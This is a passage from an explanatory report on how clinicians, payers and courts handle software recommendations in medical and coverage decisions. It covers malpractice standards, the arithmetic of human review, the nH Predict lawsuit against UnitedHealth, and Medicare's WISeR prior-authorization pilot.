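In the United States and Germany, a patient must generally prove that the physician owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury. Tacconelli and colleagues explain that both systems increasingly judge physicians by what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. An AI recommendation is one of those circumstances. A physician can still be negligent for following it unreasonably, and rejecting it does not by itself prove negligence.

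In malpractice cases, US courts have traditionally relied heavily on what physicians customarily do. The American Law Institute's recent restatement of malpractice law, which courts may choose to adopt, places more weight on reasonable care and evidence-based guidelines, according to Medical Economics (2025). As a tool becomes common and demonstrably useful, the conduct expected of a reasonable physician can change. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice (2026) that this change may already be happening faster than most physicians realize.

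Under English law, physicians are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, as long as that opinion is logically defensible. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a physician does not automatically breach this standard by not deferring to a system that is more accurate on average. But English courts expect physicians to explain departures from established protocols, and Berz argues that courts may draw adverse conclusions about a party that fails to preserve records it controls.

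Liability can therefore push a clinician to accept AI advice or to reject it. Ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) all worried that physicians could commit malpractice by relying on AI without thinking critically. One also worried about the legal effect of documenting whether a physician had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The mock-juror experiments suggest that rejecting sound advice often carries the greater legal risk.

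A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) advises physicians to record whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why. The lawyer also says that many vendors' contracts disclaim the vendor's liability and require a physician to sign off. Asking for reasons only when a physician rejects the output makes agreement the easier choice, so it is better to ask in every case.

### When review reduces errors

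Reviewers can correct a tool's mistakes, but they can also change correct results. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers wrongly change 5% of the 900 correct results, or 45. They reduce the total number of errors only if they correct more than 45 of the tool's 100 mistakes.

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool alone | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that remain | 100 | 20 | 60 |
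| Errors that reviewers add | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total wrong | 100 (10%) | 65 (6.5%) | 105 (10.5%) |

Reviewers who catch 80% of the tool's errors cut the total number of wrong results by about a third, but those who catch only 40% leave more wrong results than the tool would have produced alone.

If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *c* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*. In this example, reviewers must catch more than 45% of the tool's errors. If the tool were wrong in only 5% of cases and *f* stayed the same, they would have to catch more than 95%.

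The experiments suggest this is a practical problem. The physicians in Chanda's experiment were more accurate with the model than alone, but not more accurate than the model by itself. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so it doesn't show that payers should remove the reviewers. Suppose the 1,000 cases are all proposed refusals. The reviewers who catch 40% of the errors then restore care to 40 patients who should have it and approve 45 requests that should have been refused. If a wrong refusal does 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong approval, these reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. The result also depends on whether reviewers can change decisions in both directions. If they can only turn refusals into approvals, their mistakes cost the payer money but do not take care away from anyone.

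### Conditions for a useful override

Reviewers need information that distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones to catch a larger share of errors without making more mistaken changes. Researchers have tested this condition more than any other. Image explanations did not reliably help, citations helped physicians accept good advice but may also have made bad advice more credible, and case-by-case warnings improved performance. None of the experiments tested giving reviewers access to facts that the software lacks, for example through a call to the treating physician.

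Reviewers also need time to use that information. Qazi's first trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, and the planted errors still lowered scores. These experiments did not compare short and long reviews of the same cases, so they cannot show how much time a safe review needs. The juror experiment tested how reading a scan twice affects blame but did not test whether the second reading catches more errors.

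Participants in the diagnostic experiments always had the authority to give their own answer. But a reviewer who can only escalate a case may notice errors without being able to correct them. A mandatory signature, as in Medicare's WISeR reviews, identifies who approved a refusal, but these experiments did not test whether signing makes a reviewer more likely to find an error.

Experiments have tested only indirectly whether clinicians would override more wrong recommendations if they were protected from penalties. The juror experiments show that disagreeing with an algorithm can attract blame, and that telling jurors its error rates or having the clinician do a second reading can reduce that blame. They did not examine penalties from employers, such as those attached to the forecast-based staff targets in the nH Predict dispute.

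The argument for giving reviewers feedback is that they cannot tell whether they override too often or too rarely if they never learn the outcome. The physicians in Chanda's experiment never learned whether the model's answers were correct, and none of the other experiments compared reviewers with and without feedback. A payer's reviewer may get little feedback on refusals because few patients appeal.

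### From diagnosis to payment

Even experienced reviewers at payers are likely to accept some wrong recommendations. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Physicians who review insurance files are probably influenced in the same way, especially if they see the software's recommendation first.

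The size of the effect is much less certain. Researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations in Qazi's trials and in 12 of the last 40 in Dratsch's. A real tool may be wrong less often, which could make reviewers less alert, or it may fail repeatedly for one group of patients. Most randomized trials of diagnostic support from language models have also used written vignettes or structured tasks instead of live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. This matters less for payment decisions, because a payer's reviewer works from a file.

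Other differences matter more. A brain bleed is either present or absent, while medical necessity is a matter of judgment. The incentives also differ. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning risks a lawsuit, so ordering another test is often safer. A payer's reviewer who rejects a recommended refusal commits the employer to paying for care, while one who accepts it may hear nothing more unless the patient appeals. Fear of blame could therefore lead radiologists to order more care and payers' reviewers to approve less. None of these experiments tested payers' reviewers.

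A payer could test its own reviewers by adding past cases to their queues, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. Independent clinicians would first agree on the right result for each case. The payer could then count the wrong recommendations that reviewers caught and the correct ones they changed. It could also vary the caseload, or have some reviewers decide before seeing the software's recommendation. A low override rate on ordinary cases cannot replace this test, because it could mean either that the software is usually right or that reviewers rarely challenge it.

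## nH Predict: a length-of-stay forecast used to end nursing home coverage

Court filings and news reports about nH Predict offer some evidence of how a payer's reviewers behave when software gives them a forecast, a question the experiments on diagnosis did not answer. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. naviHealth, the company that built it, reviews nursing home care on behalf of Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

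### From patient data to a review date

In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families suing UnitedHealth list the tool's inputs as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. The tool compares these with a database of six million earlier patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), besides the length of stay, the tool estimates how much therapy the patient will receive, how much function she may regain, what help she will need at discharge and how likely she is to return to the hospital. It also estimates where similar patients went next.

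The plaintiffs call nH Predict an AI model, while UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool". Its forecast is statistical because it draws on past patients, but a court order in the case also mentions rules and medical guidelines behind the tool, so it may combine statistics with rules.

According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay and uses nH Predict to help choose the date of the next review. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days of coverage or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical director, a physician, can refuse coverage. UnitedHealth says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. In February 2026 naviHealth had about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continued stays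 and 122 medical directors, or roughly 12 coordinators for each medical director.

Even on this account, a short forecast that brings reviews forward could cause some patients to lose coverage, whether or not a physician ever looks at the forecast, because each review can end coverage. Suppose a review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage for a patient who still needs care. If the plan reviews her once in six weeks, her risk is 5%. If it reviews her every week and the errors are independent, her risk over six weeks is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

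### Payment stopped on day 17

The health news outlet STAT investigated nH Predict in a series that began in March 2023. Ross and Herman's *Denied by AI* describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who had shattered her left shoulder and was allergic to pain medicine. The algorithm forecast that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care, stopped paying on day 17 after concluding that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Medical notes from June 2019 recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help.

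More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer's decision was "at best, speculative" and that the insurer owed Walter thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. She died shortly before Christmas 2022.

The judge's finding settled what the insurer owed, but the evidence about the forecast's role comes from records that STAT obtained. Ross and Herman report that two days before a payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. The director gave a clinical reason as well as the forecast, so it is somewhat unclear from the records which mattered more. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing privacy law.

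Walter's case involved a different insurer and began before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, so it does not directly contradict what UnitedHealth says about its own plans. But it shows that a naviHealth physician used the forecast to argue for ending coverage.

KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes two similar disputes. In February 2023, Security Health Plan wanted to end coverage for Ken Drost, 87, after 16 days, exactly as many as naviHealth had predicted. Drost was recovering from hip surgery and still needed help to get out of bed and walk. The other patient, Sullivan, had a UnitedHealthcare plan. Neither her denial notice nor her nH Predict report mentioned her wound care or that she could not climb stairs, according to the copy of the story published by Medical Xpress (2023). She still lost two appeals and then a hearing before an administrative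 law judge, although UnitedHealthcare sent nobody to argue its side.

### The 1% target

UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, according to STAT's summary of the series on the Online News Association's *Denied by AI* page. STAT then reported that naviHealth aimed overall to keep stays within 1% of the days forecast, and that employees who strayed too far from the forecasts could lose their jobs. The earlier target was 3%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physicians reportedly deferred to the algorithm.

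The plaintiffs repeat the allegations about the target and the discipline. UnitedHealth denies them in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), and no court has decided who is right.

If the target existed, its effect would depend on how many patients it covered. A 1% margin is about four hours for one patient with a 17-day forecast, and 8.5 days in total for a coordinator with 50 such patients. If one of those 50 needed ten extra days, the coordinator would exceed the margin unless others left earlier than forecast.

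Random variation alone would usually exceed that margin. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, and actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. Without interference, the average stay of 50 patients would fall within 1% of the forecast only about 12% of the time. To meet the target regularly, a coordinator would have to adjust when patients left. Across several thousand patients the variation would mostly cancel out, so a company-wide target would put less pressure on each case, unless managers applied it to individual employees.

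### Advice or decision?

The four questions about how an output is used have different answers under each side's account. The plaintiffs say the forecast determines when payment stops, and staff who depart from it face discipline or dismissal. In their account, the physician's refusal has legal effect, but the forecast has already determined that decision. UnitedHealth says a coordinator who ignores the forecast is only choosing a different review date. In its account, coordinators can approve more days themselves, but only a physician can refuse coverage.

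Both sides could be right. A physician might sign every refusal, as UnitedHealth says, while coordinators worked to a target that discouraged them from approving days beyond the forecast. The most important point in dispute is therefore what consequences staff face for departing from the forecast. Coordinators face them first, because they can extend a stay without asking anyone.

A patient would struggle to tell which version describes her own case. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused to release nH Predict reports, saying they were proprietary. UnitedHealth denies this. At least one report became available, in Sullivan's case. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, patients receive a standard notice when coverage ends, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

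### The lawsuit over who decided

The estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. They want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict. Other patients joined in April 2024. A *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed in a separate suit in December 2023, makes similar allegations against the insurer Humana.

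Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. After weeks when he could not exercise, he began physical therapy at a nursing facility. UnitedHealth agrees that it paid for his care from July 1 to July 20 but not for the care that followed. The plaintiffs say that his therapist still noted weakness and paralysis, and that UnitedHealth did not review the notes. UnitedHealth denies this. The family says it paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died in July 2023.

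Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, alleges that UnitedHealth ended her coverage about two weeks after she entered a facility with pins holding her leg immobile. An outside reviewer restored her coverage on September 27, 2023, but she had received a second refusal the day before. The same reviewer upheld a later refusal in October. Kell says she asked for the doctor's name after each refusal and never got it.

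The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. They base that figure on their belief that more than 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the reversal rate on appeal is not an error rate for all refusals. It also doesn't measure how many days the forecasts were off. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market. The plaintiffs' claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal rests on a KFF study of a different market, the individual plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.

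Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims on February 13, 2025, because the Medicare Act overrides state law on the subjects it regulates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). According to UnitedHealth Group's summary of the ruling, the court would have had to judge whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable to decide those claims.

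Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both rest on UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms. In it, the insurer promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about a member's care. Tunheim reasoned that the court could enforce that promise by asking only whether the insurer "complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). UnitedHealth asked him to reconsider. He declined in June 2025 but confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the document's terms.

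The case is therefore about who made the decisions. The plaintiffs could show that a patient needed six more weeks of care and still lose if a physician had decided otherwise. If software made a decision that a careful physician would have reached anyway, they could still prove a breach, but it would be harder to prove a loss. The promise refers to both clinical staff and physicians but does not specify which of them must make a refusal. A patient whose plan made no such promise could not bring this claim.

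### The order of March 9, 2026

UnitedHealth asked to split the exchange of evidence into two stages, with the first limited to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in a September *Order* (2025). The parties then disputed seven categories of documents, and Elkins ruled on them in a March 9 *Order* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused |
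|---|---|---|
| Nursing home claims | Policies and training since 2017; documents discussing nH Predict | Records on rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals; a broad request about medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who built it | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on nursing and rehabilitation claims or projected savings | The companies' value, revenue and profits |
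| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI and such claims | Internal investigations |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Notices ending coverage | Staff involved for 300 patients; people who trained staff to use nH Predict | Staff involved for every patient in the proposed class |

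Elkins left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. She refused access to the source code because it was not relevant to the contract claims. That is reasonable if the only issue is who decided, since the code could show why the forecast was 17 days but not whether a physician simply followed it. But the refusal makes it harder for the plaintiffs' experts to test whether the forecasts are systematically too short.

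Elkins cited a US Senate staff report from October 2024 to explain why older documents were relevant. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealthcare adopted naviHealth's reviewers and forecasts in the same month, so the increase alone does not show how much was due to the forecasts and how much to stricter review. Documents from before and after the change might show how much each contributed.

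UnitedHealth had until March 30 to comply. The court extended the deadline to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*) and granted another extension in May (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

### The schedule so far

The plaintiffs still need the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on May 21, they must ask for certification by December 31, 2026. UnitedHealth's opposition is due on March 4, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on April 5. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

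Those dates may have changed. At a hearing on September 1, 2026, Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month, until October 14, to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The latest filing listed in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is a scheduling order of September 18.

Elkins also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The defense is aimed at one of the plaintiffs' theories of damages, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they paid for (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days after the hearing. By then Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull, who had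 joined the suit in 2024, had died, and their estates had replaced them.

### An audit trail that would show who decided

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. An audit trail could have recorded much of the information the plaintiffs hope to find in them at the time of each decision. In the example below, a medical director at a company like naviHealth has refused to extend coverage for the hypothetical 81-year-old woman with a broken hip and a 17-day forecast.

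| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age 81; hip fracture; walks 20 feet; lives alone; stairs not recorded | Which facts the forecast left out |
| Version | 4.2, installed March 3 | Whether a software change moved end dates |
| Output | 17 days; coordinator saw it on day 2, director on day 15 | Who knew the forecast before deciding |
| Time spent | File open for 4 minutes; director's 38th case that day | Whether the director could have read the file |
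| Records opened | Software summary only; therapy notes unopened | What evidence the director looked at |
| Reasons | "Walks with a walker; can continue therapy at home" | Whether the reasons fit this patient |
| Departures | Coordinator sought ten more days; director refused | Who tried to depart, and who prevented it |
| Targets | Stays within 1% of forecast; coordinator's caseload 2.3% over | What it would cost to depart |
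| Later reversal | Appeal reviewer restored coverage because of the stairs | Which missing fact mattered |

This record suggests that the director relied on the forecast instead of making a medical judgment. The director saw the forecast, spent four minutes on the file and never opened the notes that mentioned the stairs. If the director had read those notes, telephoned the facility and recorded that the woman climbed a full flight on day 14, the refusal would have been the same, on the same day, but it would have been a physician's decision.

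A single record can be misleading, since a quick review may mean that the case was simple. Patterns across many patients are more informative, but they can also be ambiguous. If coverage often ends on the forecast day, staff may be following the forecast, or the forecast may be accurate.

The version field can help separate those explanations. Suppose a new version cuts the forecast for similar hip patients from 20 days to 17. If the average paid stay also drops to 17 days within weeks, with no change in patients' condition on arrival or their treatment, the forecast is probably driving the decisions. If paid stays remain at 20 days, staff are probably judging for themselves.

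The March order covers documents about targets, evaluations, discipline and training. These could show whether naviHealth pressured its staff, but they are less likely to show what a physician read before signing a particular refusal. Unless naviHealth's systems logged how long physicians spent and which records they opened, the plaintiffs will have to rely on physicians' memories of cases from years earlier.

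Several fields protect clinicians as well as patients. A medical director accused of rubber-stamping a forecast can point to the recorded reasons and the list of records opened. The departures field protects the coordinator by showing that she asked for more days and who refused them. If the target is recorded, neither has to prove from memory that the employer was pressing for shorter stays. The version and output fields preserve what the software displayed that day, even if the vendor later changes it.

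If a payer records only how long a clinician spent on a case, the record can harm the clinician. Four minutes looks careless if the reader doesn't know that the clinician had already reviewed 37 cases, so the payer should record the caseload too. Recording reversals gives reviewers feedback they usually lack, but a manager could also use those records to punish someone for an honest mistake in a close case.

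## WISeR: Medicare reviews in which a clinician must sign every refusal

The public learned mainly from reporters and a lawsuit how naviHealth reviewed nursing home stays. In January 2026 the US government started its own software-assisted review program, with published rules on what the software may do and what only a clinician may do.

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, is a pilot program in traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS assigned a private technology company to each state and plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

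Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, meaning approval before care is given. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which covers physicians' services and outpatient care, was subject to this requirement, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. WISeR extends prior authorization to more than a dozen types of care, including spinal steroid injections for pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion, arthroscopic surgery for knee osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

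CMS invited companies to use artificial intelligence, machine learning or "algorithmic decision logic", which can mean fixed rules. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the program's records, says little is known about the systems the companies chose or the data behind them.

### From request to appeal

Suppose a 74-year-old man in Texas has a fractured vertebra, and his surgeon wants to stabilize it by injecting bone cement. The procedure is on WISeR's list. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describe what happens next.

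1. **Request.** The surgeon sends the man's records to the review company, either directly or through the regional claims contractor, a private insurer that processes Medicare's bills. If the patient's details are invalid or the procedure is not on the list, the company dismisses the request without considering whether he needs the treatment.
2. **Review.** The company uses its software to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
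3. **Approval.** The company can approve the request without involving a clinician. The approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare then pays if the surgeon bills correctly and the records support the claim.
4. **Refusal.** Before the company refuses, a clinician with relevant expertise must review the request and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. The surgeon receives a letter with a detailed explanation, and the patient receives a copy.
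5. **Resubmission.** The surgeon can add evidence and ask again, as many times as necessary.
6. **Peer-to-peer discussion.** When resubmitting, the surgeon can ask to speak with a company clinician who has expertise in the condition. The company must reach a decision in that conversation or, if circumstances prevent it, within 24 hours.
7. **Treatment at financial risk.** The surgeon can operate despite the refusal, but must first give the patient a written notice that Medicare will probably not pay. A patient who signs it and goes ahead generally owes the bill if Medicare refuses.
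8. **Claim.** The surgeon bills Medicare, and the claims contractor denies the claim because of the earlier refusal, without another medical review.
9. **Appeal.** The surgeon or the patient can now use Medicare's formal appeals process.

Resubmission and peer-to-peer discussion are forms of escalation, because the surgeon is asking the company to change its own result. Nobody outside the company reconsiders the case until the formal appeal. That appeal requires a denied claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the procedure, so a patient who cannot risk the bill may never get to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, a patient can contest a refusal before treatment.

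The company must explain in its letter that the surgeon has the right to resubmit the request, or can provide the treatment, have the claim denied and then appeal. CMS does not require the letter to include the reviewing clinician's name or the software's recommendation. Without those details, the surgeon can dispute the stated reasons but cannot tell who made the decision or how much the software influenced it.

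A surgeon can also skip the request, operate and send the bill. The claims contractor then holds payment while the review company asks for the records, and the surgeon has 45 days to supply them. A clinician must review every claim on this route, including those the company approves, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The next step after a denial is a formal appeal, but by then someone has already paid for the staff, the operating room and the cement.

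### How the companies earn money

Regional claims contractors receive payment for the cost of their reviews. WISeR's companies instead receive a share of the spending that their refusals avert, and nothing for approvals. For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays:

*B* × (1 − *d*) × *s* × *q*

*B* is the average Medicare payment for the procedure and related services in the state over the previous year, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* is the percentage of such claims that contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. The company's share *s* is 25%, although EFF said it was up to 20% when it sued in March. The quality multiplier *q* depends on the accuracy and timeliness of the company's decisions. A CMS reporting guide that EFF obtained shows that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%.

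For the man with the fractured vertebra, assume *B* is $5,000 and *d* is 3%. Both figures are illustrative, but the 25% share is the actual rate.

| What happens | Company receives |
|---|---|
| It approves the request | $0 |
| It refuses, and the refusal stands | $1,212.50 |
| It refuses, the refusal stands, and its quality score is low enough for a 10% cut | $1,091.25 |
| It refuses, then approves a resubmission within 120 days | $0 |
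| It refuses, he has the procedure, and he wins an appeal | $0, after CMS withholds or takes back the payment |

CMS argues that this design discourages wrong refusals. A company earns only one payment for a given patient, provider and service within 120 days, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. It therefore has a reason to get the first decision right if surgeons usually resubmit refused requests.

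But the argument weakens when surgeons give up. If they reverse three out of four wrong refusals, the company still earns an average of about $303 from each one, so it loses money on wrong refusals only if the extra reviews cost more than that.

The quality cut is also small compared with what a company can earn from more refusals. In this example, a company with 1,000 refusals that stand would lose $121,250 to a 10% cut, which it could recover with 112 more such refusals. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot. Those powers probably restrain a company more than the quality score does, if the audits are frequent and careful enough to find the errors.

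Resubmission is probably the more useful check for patients, because it is free and can succeed before treatment. The threat of losing money on appeal matters less when few patients can afford to appeal.

Providers can also earn an exemption from review if a company approves at least 90% of their requests in an assessment period, with a minimum of ten requests. The first exemptions were due to begin in Washington on July 6, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). The article also cites early data from Texas, where 62% of requests were initially approved. If only those first decisions counted, a provider with that approval rate would have about a 6% chance of reaching 90% in ten requests. Companies may lower the threshold but not raise it. They have little financial reason to lower it, because they can't earn money by refusing requests from exempt providers.

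### Records from the first months

EFF sued under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages of records in September. On October 27, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, including letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies during the pilot's first three months. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters and the companies' replies.

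| Company | CMS's complaint | Written reply in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6: 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20: its online portal was still not working by an extended deadline of February 5 | None |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27: it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Said that it had joined about a month late, that the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
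| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17: some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals | None |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's payments. EFF reports that CMS also required one from Virtix Health. In *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, Virtix says that it compares clinical records with Medicare's criteria and that it joined the pilot because it could do the work with speed, accuracy and respect.

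The letters are evidence that CMS noticed problems early and acted on them, but also that the clinician's signature protects patients less than it seems to. A surgeon who receives a blank letter does not know what to add to a resubmission, even if a careful physician reviewed the request. An unanswered request is not a refusal, so no clinician has to sign anything while the patient waits.

EFF found one request for approval that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone, whereas arranging and completing the whole procedure used to take about two weeks, according to Hanson. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to a report from the office of Sen.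 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Critics of the pilot in Congress have cited such figures against it, but CMS's own letters describe similar backlogs elsewhere.

In Ohio, the delay may have come from paperwork rather than medical judgment, if Innovaccer approved every request as planned. About a month before the launch, the company told CMS that its software was not fully tested and that it would approve all requests automatically until the software was ready. Ohio providers still complained in March about long waits. One described cases waiting more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Providers need that number to schedule the procedure and get paid, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

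### How often the companies refused

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. *New Report*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts approvals at 47% of the Washington contractor's decisions through March 30.

Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 93% of requests, but those requests cover many kinds of care. CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected that many were unnecessary. Some refusals are also due to missing documents, and a surgeon who supplies them may then get approval. The low approval rates do not show how many refusals were wrong, but they help explain why CMS questioned Virtix's decisions.

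It is also unclear how much time clinicians spent on each refusal. If each of 20,000 refusals took 15 minutes, the total would be 5,000 hours, or about ten clinicians working full-time for three months. At four minutes each, three clinicians could sign them all in the same period. CMS could resolve this by publishing how many clinicians each company uses and how long they spend on a refusal.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, the Texas company, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". That is a safer design than one in which software recommends refusals. But a clinician must still review the requests that the software did not approve, and the experiments on diagnosis suggest that reviewers will often defer to software. EFF argues that human reviewers offer real protection only if they have enough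 time to evaluate each request and the authority to override the software, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### Fewer procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first independent estimate of the pilot's effect on care in a JAMA research letter on October 26, 2026. They used more than 310 million patient records from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics (HealthDay, 2026). They compared the six pilot states with all other states and the District of Columbia, before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026).

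The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other states from the change in the pilot states. For example, if injections fell by 10% in the pilot states and by 2% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the pilot would be a fall of about 8 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the pilot.

Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, or about 110 visits a month in a typical pilot state. Visits for the other targeted services fell by 19.5%, or about 56 a month. According to TechTarget, Neprash and Barnett found no significant change in services outside the pilot. This makes it more likely that the reviews caused the declines.

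Neprash said the study cannot yet show whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Visit counts don't show why a patient wanted an injection or what happened to those who went without one. The missing care could include unneeded procedures that companies rightly refused, needed procedures they wrongly refused, and procedures doctors never requested because of the paperwork.

Some of the missing care may also have been delayed rather than prevented. If the pilot stopped no procedures but pushed every one back by four weeks, four weeks' worth would fall outside the 26-week study period, reducing the count by about 15%. A uniform delay would produce a sharp drop in January and then a recovery, so monthly figures could show how much of the decline it explains. Other patients may have gone elsewhere. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for future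 treatments to avoid the approval process.

Researchers would have to follow patients who did not get the care to find out whether they needed it. CMS says it may monitor whether these patients turn to surgery or new pain medication, and whether emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths increase. It also plans an independent evaluation. Those results will matter more than the number of procedures avoided, because a program that refused necessary care would also reduce procedures.

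### The government's case

CMS cites an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is wasteful. It also cites an official advisory commission's narrower estimate that low-value services cost traditional Medicare between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022. Traditional Medicare pays providers for each service, which gives them a reason to perform more.

Unneeded treatment can also injure people, since an unnecessary operation exposes a patient to the risk of complications with little prospect of benefit. CMS cites a 2019 study that linked care from providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients.

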